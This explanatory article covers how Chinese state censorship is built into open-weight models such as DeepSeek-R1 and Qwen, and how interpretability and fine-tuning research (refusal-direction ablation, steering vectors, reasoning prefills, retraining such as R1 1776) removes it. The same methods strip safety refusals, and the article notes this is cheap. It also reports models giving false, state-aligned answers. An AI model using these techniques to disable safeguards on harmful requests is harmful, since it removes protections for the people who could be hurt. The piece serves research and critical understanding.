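# Using published interpretability and fine-tuning research to remove state censorship from AI models

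## How state censorship gets into a model that anyone can download

State censorship of AI models means that a government requires AI companies to keep certain political subjects out of their models' answers or to have the models give the official position. Nearly all the evidence concerns China, where the law has imposed such duties on public AI services since August 2023. Chinese companies release many of their models as open-weight models, which means that anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. People outside China who download a censored model get the censorship with it, but they can try to remove it. Decensoring is any change to a model that aims to make it answer questions its developer trained it to refuse or give slanted answers to for political reasons.

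DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, censors questions about 4 June 1989, when the Chinese army shot its way through Beijing to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. A month later, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained copy of the model. Sherwood News reported that R1 1776 no longer censored queries about Tiananmen Square, based on Perplexity's tests of its own product. eWeek described how the two models answered a question about Taiwan and the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 made no financial forecast and restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 offered an analysis and named ways in which China might retaliate, such as export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. The two models share an architecture and nearly everything they learned, and Perplexity's extra round of training accounts for the difference.

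### What is in the download

The parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers set during training. The model uses them to turn input text into new lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer, until the last layer predicts the next fragment of text. The activations change with every prompt, but the weights stay the same until someone edits them or trains the model further.

A developer produces the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model picks up most of what it knows by learning to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. One common form of fine-tuning is preference training. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare candidate answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns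 to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. Newer variants replace much of the human rating with a written set of principles.

This procedure doesn't specify which replies the raters should prefer. If they reward "I can't help with that" as the reply to a request for bomb-making instructions, training produces a safety refusal, a refusal to help with something dangerous or criminal. If they reward the same reply to a question about an imprisoned dissident, training produces a political refusal, a refusal to answer because the subject is sensitive to a state.

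### Four places to censor, two of which travel

Censorship can first enter a model through its training data. Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out problematic information and building a database of forbidden keywords. The model never learns the facts that the filter removes, and no later adjustment can restore them without supplying them. Data can also carry a slant that no developer chose. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on research in which Meta's Llama 2 gave more Beijing-friendly answers after further training on 6,400 state-scripted items. The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English.

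Post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training just described, also changes the model's weights. In *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, the developer leonardlin assembled a set of political prompts and checked by hand that Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small downloadable model from Alibaba, refused them, with no website involved that could have filtered the answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports similar behavior in open-weight models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Asked about Tiananmen, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, they often refuse, deflect or assert falsehoods, but sometimes they answer correctly. The models must therefore retain at least some of the knowledge after post-training, and decensoring depends on that knowledge.

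The company's hidden instructions and service filters are not part of the download. The instructions, or system prompt, are text that an operator places before the user's message to set the model's role and limits. Someone who runs the weights at home writes their own. Filters are separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's replies. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, located these filters by intercepting the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They sent 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each version five times. DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. When asked in Chinese "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", its input filter blocked the question before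 the model wrote anything.

Blocks at the output reveal more about the model, because they act after it has started to answer. When asked who leads China, DeepSeek's model would begin to reply, but once the name Xi Jinping appeared, the filter would cut the reply off and replace it with an error message. For DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the text that had already reached the user's computer was often close to a full answer, so in those cases the filter was withholding an answer the model had largely given. Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source versions of these models lack such filters.

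This helps explain why early users of DeepSeek reported such different behavior. Fortune (2025) found the censorship most active on the hosted service, while a small version of R1 running on a laptop answered questions about Tiananmen and the repression of Uyghurs. The laptop test is weaker evidence about R1 than it seems, because the small versions are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, and they keep some of their original knowledge and behavior.

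### What Chinese law asks of a model

Since 15 August 2023, public AI services in China have had to comply with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same clause bans the promotion of terrorism, violence and obscenity, so it groups criticism of the state with material most countries would restrict. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the model, for example by further training. Article 17 requires any service able to sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms. By November 2025, according to CEIAS, a think tank on Asian affairs, 611 services and 306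 apps had completed the registration required before a public launch.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A laboratory that only posted weights for foreigners to download would therefore appear to be exempt. DeepSeek and Alibaba are covered because they run public chat services, and the weights they publish also show signs of political training.

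The Measures do not specify how a company proves that its model complies. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, made companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. Those figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) reproduces the passage.

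The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, now sets out the tests publicly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted it. It requires at least 2,000 questions to test content, at least 500 that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse. These minimums are far lower than the reported numbers. Companies must refresh all three sets at least monthly. The content test covers 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to disclosing other people's trade secrets. Earlier in development, providers must discard any data source in which more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy".

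The standard tests the model's original output, without further processing, and requires at least 90 percent of it to be free of the listed risks. A filter on the company's website can't help it pass, so the company has to change the model itself, which is what people download. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the must-refuse questions but no more than 5 percent of the must-answer ones, which have to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". Refusing these questions counts against the model, and so does giving an answer that harms the national image. Models therefore often give a state-aligned answer, meaning one that does not refuse but repeats the official position or leaves out whatever contradicts it.

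Sample questions show more clearly how far the political categories stretch. The China Media Project examined a set that a key body in the drafting process had helped to write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity".

Enforcement is harder to judge. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as a recommended one. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear whether the stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete and update their models so fast. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and that some officials fear over-regulation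 will make China fall behind the United States.

### How much the models censor

The most careful measurement so far is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order (somewhat fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot). They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a stock phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judgement more than 90 percent of the time. They counted a reply as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct answer.

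The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, at the lowest randomness setting that Pan and Xu tried for each model.

| Model | Origin | Refusals (%) | Average length (characters) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2 | 172 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5 | 265 | 22.6 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 31.7 | 180 | 17.7 |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9 | 422 | 8.6 |
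| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 2.8 | 319 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | US | 2.4 | 377 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3 | 315 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0.0 | 513 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.0 | 965 | 8.0 |

The gap in refusals is clear, but the differences in length and inaccuracy are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Chinese models give shorter answers on average, but much of the difference comes from their refusals and from GPT-4o's unusually long answers. With refusals removed, DeepSeek's answers are about 390 to 425 characters long, which is similar to GPT-4's or longer. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot stand out on inaccuracy, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM do not differ significantly from GPT-3.5.

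The inaccurate answers still matter because users may not recognise them as censorship. Some dispute the question's premise. One Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others omit the main point, as when a model described Chinese internet policy without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Others are made up, such as one model's claim that Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in custody, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

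Pan and Xu tested explanations other than government pressure. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that slanted Chinese-language data is not the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about the 1911 Revolution or Deng Xiaoping. If the cause were weaker technology or different commercial aims, the Chinese models should have done equally badly on these questions. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, then on ethnic issues, and seldom on historical events or leaders. ChatGLM, the mildest of the four, was also the only one tested in a version that predated the Interim Measures, though its academic origins may explain its mildness just as well.

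Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational, describes the models only as they were when tested, and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They tested the models through the APIs that companies offer to developers, where a refusal may come from the model's weights or from a separate filter. The 36 percent refusal rate for DeepSeek is therefore a poor guide to how often the downloaded model refuses.

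To train a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen, developers use methods that researchers published to make models helpful and safe. Outsiders use the same open literature to undo that training. Ball and Hackemann argue that the field is unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, but Perplexity has used post-training to remove censorship. Does open publication help censors more than it helps the people trying to evade them?

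## Finding the direction that makes a model refuse

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove many of its refusals without retraining it. The technique comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what models compute internally. Its best-known version comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied safety refusals in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, erasing a single pattern in the activations stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding the pattern made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

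### Two averages and a subtraction

At any given layer, the activations for one word run to several thousand numbers. These can serve as the coordinates of a point, and prompts that have something in common tend to land near each other. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is an arrow that points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. To study political refusals, a researcher would compare questions that the model refuses with similar questions that it answers:

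r = (mean activation of refused prompts) − (mean activation of answered prompts)

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, an arrow of length 1 that keeps only the direction. This is the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, one measures how far x extends along r̂ and subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The dot product x · r̂ does the measuring. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

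Suppose activations had only two numbers, and refused prompts averaged (4, 1) while answered prompts averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives r̂ = (1, 0). A new prompt with the activation (3.5, 2) has a component of 3.5 along that direction, and removing it leaves (0, 2), with the second number unchanged. In a real model, the hope is that the thousands of other dimensions contain the information about the subject and also stay unchanged.

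The example also shows two weaknesses. The edit overshoots, since it leaves a 0 in first place where the average answered prompt has a 1. More seriously, the first number may not mean "refuse". Refused and answered prompts also differ in subject, and a difference of averages includes everything that consistently separates the two groups. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. They call their paper an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

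### Steering and abliteration

Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs. An operator can add r, subtract it or project it out with the formula above. The weights stay the same, so the operator can stop steering at any time. In the example, subtracting the whole difference (3, 0) from (3.5, 2) gives (0.5, 2).

Abliteration makes the removal permanent. Each layer of a model uses tables of weights, called matrices, to add its results to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Arditi and colleagues showed that one can take the refusal direction out of every matrix W that writes to this total:

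W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

In the two-number example, this replaces the top row of each matrix with zeros, so no layer can write anything into the first coordinate. The edit has exactly the same effect as projecting the direction out at every layer during use. Other people can download the edited weights and run them with ordinary software. Such models are now called "abliterated", a name that came from a developer called FailSpy, according to leonardlin.

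The method needs no example answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5. It also did little harm to general ability. The largest Qwen model in the study went from 77.2 to 76.5 percent on a broad knowledge test and from 75.5 to 76.3 percent on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which the largest model in each of the five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. Questions about censored history are similar, so good mathematics scores are weak evidence that an abliterated model will answer those questions truthfully.

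### A weekend with Qwen2

The developer Leonard Lin (leonardlin) soon tried abliteration on political refusals. Lin had published a write-up, *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, by 9 June 2024, when Willison (2024) linked to it on his blog. Lin started the project, named deccp, to check whether Alibaba's Qwen2 was a suitable base for further training. Lin came up with political questions with help from GPT-4o and Claude Opus, then checked them by hand and kept about 95 that Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused.

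Abliteration cut the refusal rate on these questions from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. The model's overall score on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 0.4345 to 0.4285. But when asked in English about the internment camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the edited model gave a state-aligned answer, saying the camps were "a complete lie" made up to hold back China's development. The original model always refused that question in English, but it gave nearly the same denial when Lin asked in Chinese.

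Lin counted refusals but did not score the answers for accuracy, so we don't know how many of the newly answered questions were answered correctly. Before the edit, the model refused over 80 percent fewer of the questions in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what Pan and Xu found across nine models. Lin included only questions that caused refusals in English, which explains at least part of this difference. The Chinese replies ranged from lectures on obeying the law to nationalist propaganda, so the low refusal rate was not a sign of openness. Lin concluded that people who object to this slant should avoid the model, and suggested that further training on good answers would probably correct the slant better than abliteration.

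### Weighting the averages

Sorting prompts into two groups treats a prompt the model always refuses the same as one it refuses slightly more than half the time. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) instead gives each prompt a score. It marks many possible openings of the model's reply as refusal (1), compliance (−1) or unclear (0), then averages the marks, giving more weight to likelier openings. If a model refuses a prompt with 80 percent probability and complies with 20 percent, the prompt scores 0.6.

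The scores then serve as weights in the average:

v(refuse) = Σ refusal(x) · (h(x) − h₀) / Σ refusal(x)

In this formula, h(x) is the activation at the end of prompt x, and h₀ is the average activation for prompts whose scores are near zero. The sums cover the prompts that the model tends to refuse and give the most weight to the clearest refusals. Cyberey and Evans compute a compliance vector in the same way, scale it and the refusal vector to length 1, and subtract one from the other.

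They also changed how steering works. Their method first moves an activation to the neutral point along the vector, then pushes it by an amount that a dial, λ, controls:

h′ = h − proj(h) + λv*

Here proj(h) is the part of h along the vector, measured from h₀, and v* is the vector scaled so that λ = 1 corresponds to full refusal. In the two-number example, suppose neutral prompts average (2.5, 1), halfway between refused and answered prompts. The activation (3.5, 2) first moves to (2.5, 2). With λ = −1 it then moves to (1, 2), where ordinary answered prompts are, so the overshoot disappears. With λ = 1 it moves to (4, 2) instead, and the model refuses more.

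Cyberey and Evans extracted these vectors from harmful and harmless instructions. Across eight chat models, setting λ to −1 reduced the average probability of refusal on a standard set of misuse requests from 66–97 percent to 2–16 percent. With λ at 0, the models refused about half the time, as expected if the vector captures the choice between refusing and complying. None of this involved political questions. A later variant in *Refusal Steering* (2025) is meant to remove only political refusals.

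### Models that skip their reasoning

Cyberey and Evans studied political censorship in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested three small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, all based on Qwen2.5. They used 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 questions that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. On many of the political questions, the models opened the reasoning section and immediately closed it, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression.

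| Model | Prompts | Refused (%) | Skipped reasoning (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Harmful | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| | Harmless | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| | Politically sensitive | 25.0 | 59.8 | 24.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | Harmful | 23.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| | Harmless | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| | Politically sensitive | 32.4 | 75.3 | 31.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | Harmful | 25.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
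| | Harmless | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| | Politically sensitive | 43.6 | 74.8 | 41.6 |

The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 percent of the political questions but on no more than about 5 percent of the harmful requests. At least 95 percent of the political refusals came without any reasoning, while most safety refusals came after the model had reasoned, sometimes with a remark that the request might break its guidelines. A count of refusals would miss another 33 to 44 percent of the political questions, which the models answered without reasoning or a stock refusal phrase, often in line with the Chinese government's position.

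Cyberey and Evans infer that DeepSeek may have added thought suppression as a separate form of censorship, and that the company seems to put political control ahead of safety. The table is weaker evidence for the second claim, because a higher refusal rate on the political questions partly reflects how they were chosen. Some came from Lin's list, which contains only questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and the rest came from a collection of prompts likely to trigger censorship in Chinese models. The harmful requests came from general safety tests not tailored to these models.

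The claim that thought suppression is itself a form of censorship is easier to test. If empty reasoning causes refusals, forcing a model to skip its reasoning should make it refuse ordinary questions too. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter R1 model that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama instead of Qwen. They gave it 100 harmless questions that it normally answered and forced its reasoning section to be empty. It refused three of them, including one about types of tea.

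Rager and colleagues also examined a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals. The model had skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the replies with skipped reasoning were refusals. The other 40 percent included short answers to harmless questions and longer ones that followed the party line. This fits the results for the Qwen-based models. Skipped reasoning appears in models built on both an American and a Chinese base model, which suggests that it came from DeepSeek's training.

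However, Rager and colleagues also compared the scores that the model gave to "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word after the reasoning. The gap was 3.43 times as large with empty reasoning as with normal reasoning, which they take as evidence that empty reasoning makes refusal more likely. That follows only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" in both conditions. If "Okay" scored higher in both, the same ratio would mean that refusal had become less likely. The count of three refusals in 100 is easier to interpret, and it indicates that skipping the reasoning is seldom enough to cause a refusal. It is more likely that recognising a sensitive subject leads the model both to skip the reasoning and to refuse or give the official answer. But the test used only harmless questions, so empty reasoning may still have more effect when the subject is sensitive.

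Restoring the reasoning does change some political answers. Cyberey and Evans built a second vector for this purpose, with weights based on how strongly the model favoured ending its reasoning at once over continuing it. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter model against this vector, it explained why the Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China and mentioned government censorship. On Taiwan, its answer changed with the steering strength, λ. Without steering, the model repeated the One-China principle. At λ = −0.5 it acknowledged that the question was complex, and at λ = −1.5 it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. It would be a mistake to treat the last answer as the model's uncensored opinion, because the researchers' choice of λ helped determine which answer it gave.

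A simpler way to restore the reasoning is to write its first words and let the model continue. Rager and colleagues show an R1 model that refused to discuss Tiananmen but described the student-led protests once its reasoning began with "I know that." They warn that such openings can carry the tester's bias into the answer. The reasoning this method uncovers can also be slanted. The China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose reasoning, exposed this way, contained instructions to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism, so making that model reason for longer would not remove the slant.

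### More than one direction

Later research has undermined the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searches for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. The method starts from a random direction and adjusts it until adding it causes refusals and removing it stops them without changing harmless answers. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the researchers found cones of such directions, which are sets whose members can be mixed in any positive proportions to give another direction that controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so that removing one has little effect on how the others operate. Using the optimised directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40 percent on average compared with using the difference of averages.

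Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. They compared 11 sets of prompts, which covered crime and hate speech but also requests that lacked information or asked for something the model can't do. Each set gave a different direction. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. But adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

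Removing a direction, which is what decensoring requires, was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind. None of the sets dealt with state censorship, but the results suggest that the choice of prompts matters a great deal, and that removing a direction computed from requests for dangerous help may leave some political refusals in place.

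### Removing a political direction

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared 24 political questions about Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Covid-19 and China's leadership with 24 matching questions on other subjects. Frank averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from four models. Frank grouped the questions by sensitivity, regardless of whether the model refused them, so the direction may capture the subject more than the refusal.

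Frank first tested whether models represent political sensitivity. A simple classifier could separate political from neutral questions perfectly using the models' activations, but it did equally well on food and technology, and even on randomly shuffled labels, because some dividing line always exists with only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions. Frank then used a harder test, training the classifier on five political topics and trying it on a sixth. It scored between 94 and 100 percent across eight models, compared with about 50 percent for shuffled labels. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as something general. They include Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, an American model, so representing a subject as sensitive does not by itself make a model follow the Chinese government's line.

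The effect of removing the direction depended on the topic. In Qwen3-8B, removing a direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals on that subject from about 100 percent to zero. Removing one computed from eight topics together cut refusals across those topics only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. Directions also did not transfer between models. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, GLM-4-9B refused four of 48 questions instead of five.

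Frank concludes that removal gave accurate answers in three of the four models, but accuracy rose only slightly in a sample pooled from those three. Human readers judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the removal and 17 of 32 after it, and evasive answers fell from six to four. These models had refused only about 4 to 10 percent of Frank's questions before the edit, so there was little refusal to remove. The edit did them no obvious harm, but there is little evidence that it made them more truthful.

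Qwen3-8B did much worse. Of 96 answers after the removal, 39 percent described the wrong event, another 20 percent gave the wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate. The model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism and then punished it. Frank's explanation is that the political direction in this model also carries facts about the events, so removing the censorship also removes the knowledge.

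The strength of the intervention may also explain some of the invented history. Frank multiplied the part to be removed by between 2 and 20, where 1 would have removed it exactly, and refusals disappeared only at 8. In the two-number example, a factor of 8 turns 3.5 into −24.5, far beyond the value of any normal prompt. Removing a safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events, which supports Frank's account but doesn't rule out this explanation.

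Frank also compared the political directions with directions computed from dangerous requests. In four of five models the two were almost at right angles, which suggests that one could remove political refusals and leave safety refusals alone. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, their similarity was 0.93 in the early layers, but it fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions. The estimates depend heavily on the prompts used. For Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, the similarity was 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120 pairs. Directions at right angles also don't show that the model refuses the two kinds of prompt by separate means. Questions about Tiananmen and requests for weapons differ in subject, so the model could represent the two subjects separately and still use the same machinery to refuse both.

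Newer models may produce fewer refusals for these methods to use. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, refused none of the 16 political questions that Frank asked it in Chinese. An AI judge gave its answers the maximum score for following the party's narrative. A method that compares refused prompts with answered ones can't find a refusal direction if the model answers every prompt.

### From directions to circuits

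A direction describes where refused and answered prompts differ, but not which parts of the model create the difference. In a follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looks for those parts among the attention heads, small components that carry information from one word of the text to another. Frank concludes that one of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, in layer 17, acts as a gate. When a prompt is politically sensitive, this head picks up the sensitive word and starts a signal that heads in later layers amplify until the model refuses. On matched neutral prompts, it attends mostly to punctuation.

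To test this, Frank took 120 pairs of sensitive and neutral prompts and swapped the head's activation between the two prompts in each pair. Frank measured how much less likely a normal answer was after the sensitive prompt than after the neutral one. Giving the sensitive prompt the neutral activation closed 1.1 percent of that gap. The effect was small, but a combined measure of the swaps in both directions exceeded all 10,000 random comparisons. Switching the head off also weakened five of the six later heads that Frank examined. Frank ran the swap on only ten preselected heads, so the test could have missed a more important one.

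Finding the gate has not yet produced a better way to remove refusals. Frank found similar gates in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested the models' responses without them. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test prompts both before and after Frank switched off its gate. Disabling 26 heads across several layers reduced refusals to 18, while a comparable intervention in Gemma-2-2B prevented only one refusal in 30. Many components contribute to a refusal, so the others can largely make up for the loss of one. Projecting out a direction at every layer avoids this problem because it removes whatever any component adds along that direction, but it also removes any knowledge that lies along it.

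## Retraining a model to answer: R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Fine-tuning can change what a model answers as well as whether it refuses. The developer collects sensitive questions, pairs each with a good answer and trains the model until it gives similar answers. Two American companies did this with the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity released R1 1776 first, and Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025.

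Refusals were only a small part of R1's censorship. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that at least one of three American models treated as harmful. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 percent of cases, and openly refused in the other 2.7 percent. A method that only stops refusals could leave most of this censorship in place.

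### How Perplexity built its training set

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the first steps of the retraining from Perplexity's announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776*. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in several languages, and ran it on its users' questions. It kept 40,000 prompts that the classifier had flagged with high confidence, that users had explicitly allowed it to train on, and that contained no personal information.

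Real questions have an advantage over purpose-written ones because censored subjects often come up in questions about something else, as Taiwan does in a question about Nvidia's share price. However, the high threshold favours prompts that are plainly about a censored topic over those that only touch on one. Perplexity also selected the prompts by subject, so the set may include some that R1 already answered well.

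Each prompt then needed a factual answer and a record of the reasoning that led to it. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity wrote these in the style of R1's usual reasoning. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company found this one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from. eWeek reports that Perplexity trained the model with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models.

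### What the training changes

At each step of its answer, a model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability. Fine-tuning on example answers normally means adjusting the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the fragment at position t in the example answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that fragment given the prompt and the fragments before it. The loss is high when the model assigns the example answer a low probability.

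Suppose that R1, when asked about Tiananmen, has a 0.98 probability of closing its reasoning section immediately and a 0.02 probability of producing the first word of the training example's reasoning. That word adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1, and the model mostly stops skipping its reasoning on that prompt. The same formula applies to every later fragment of the example, including those that determine the dates, names and tone of the final answer, so one procedure can reduce thought suppression, refusals and state-aligned answers together.

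Fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, so it can in principle teach facts that the developer's filters kept out of the original data. It teaches errors in the examples just as readily, so the quality of the answers matters more than their number. Editing a refusal direction provides no example answers, so the model writes whatever it would have written had it not refused. That may be the official line or, as Frank found, an account of the wrong event.

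### Perplexity's own tests

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 multilingual examples. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the judges rated none of R1 1776's answers as censored, compared with about 85 percent of the original R1's. The figure was about 73 percent for DeepSeek's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, about 5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1 percent for o3-mini and zero for GPT-4o.

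Perplexity designed and ran this test itself and did not say how it divided the judging between people and machines. The test also measured evasion, so it might not catch frank answers that were wrong.

Perplexity also ran the capability tests. On three of four public benchmarks, R1 1776 and R1 differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the fourth, the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8 percent and R1 scored 80.96 percent. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap is about a third of a problem. Perplexity concluded that decensoring had no impact on core reasoning, but all four benchmarks are in English.

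The company also released a smaller version, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports that its score for "China Censorship" fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while its general knowledge score fell only from 88.52 to 88.40. The starting censorship score is hard to reconcile with the results of Naseh and colleagues, who tested the same Llama model, before Perplexity retrained it, on 10,030 prompts and found censorship in only 0.15 percent of its replies. They counted refusals and template-like replies, mostly to questions taken from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Perplexity also counted answers that were too sanitised. A censorship rate evidently depends so much on the prompts and the definition of censorship that it means little outside the test that produced it.

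### An outside check on accuracy

Naseh and colleagues also ran all 10,030 prompts through R1 1776, using Perplexity's service, and found no refusals or stock answers. This supports Perplexity's main claim with prompts the company did not choose.

They then checked the answers' accuracy by comparing them with answers from the original R1. To get R1 to answer, they wrote the first words of its reasoning, as Rager and colleagues did, and repeated them when necessary. This worked on 97.86 percent of the prompts. They had two OpenAI models pick the more factual answer to each of 600 prompts. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58 percent of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5 percent.

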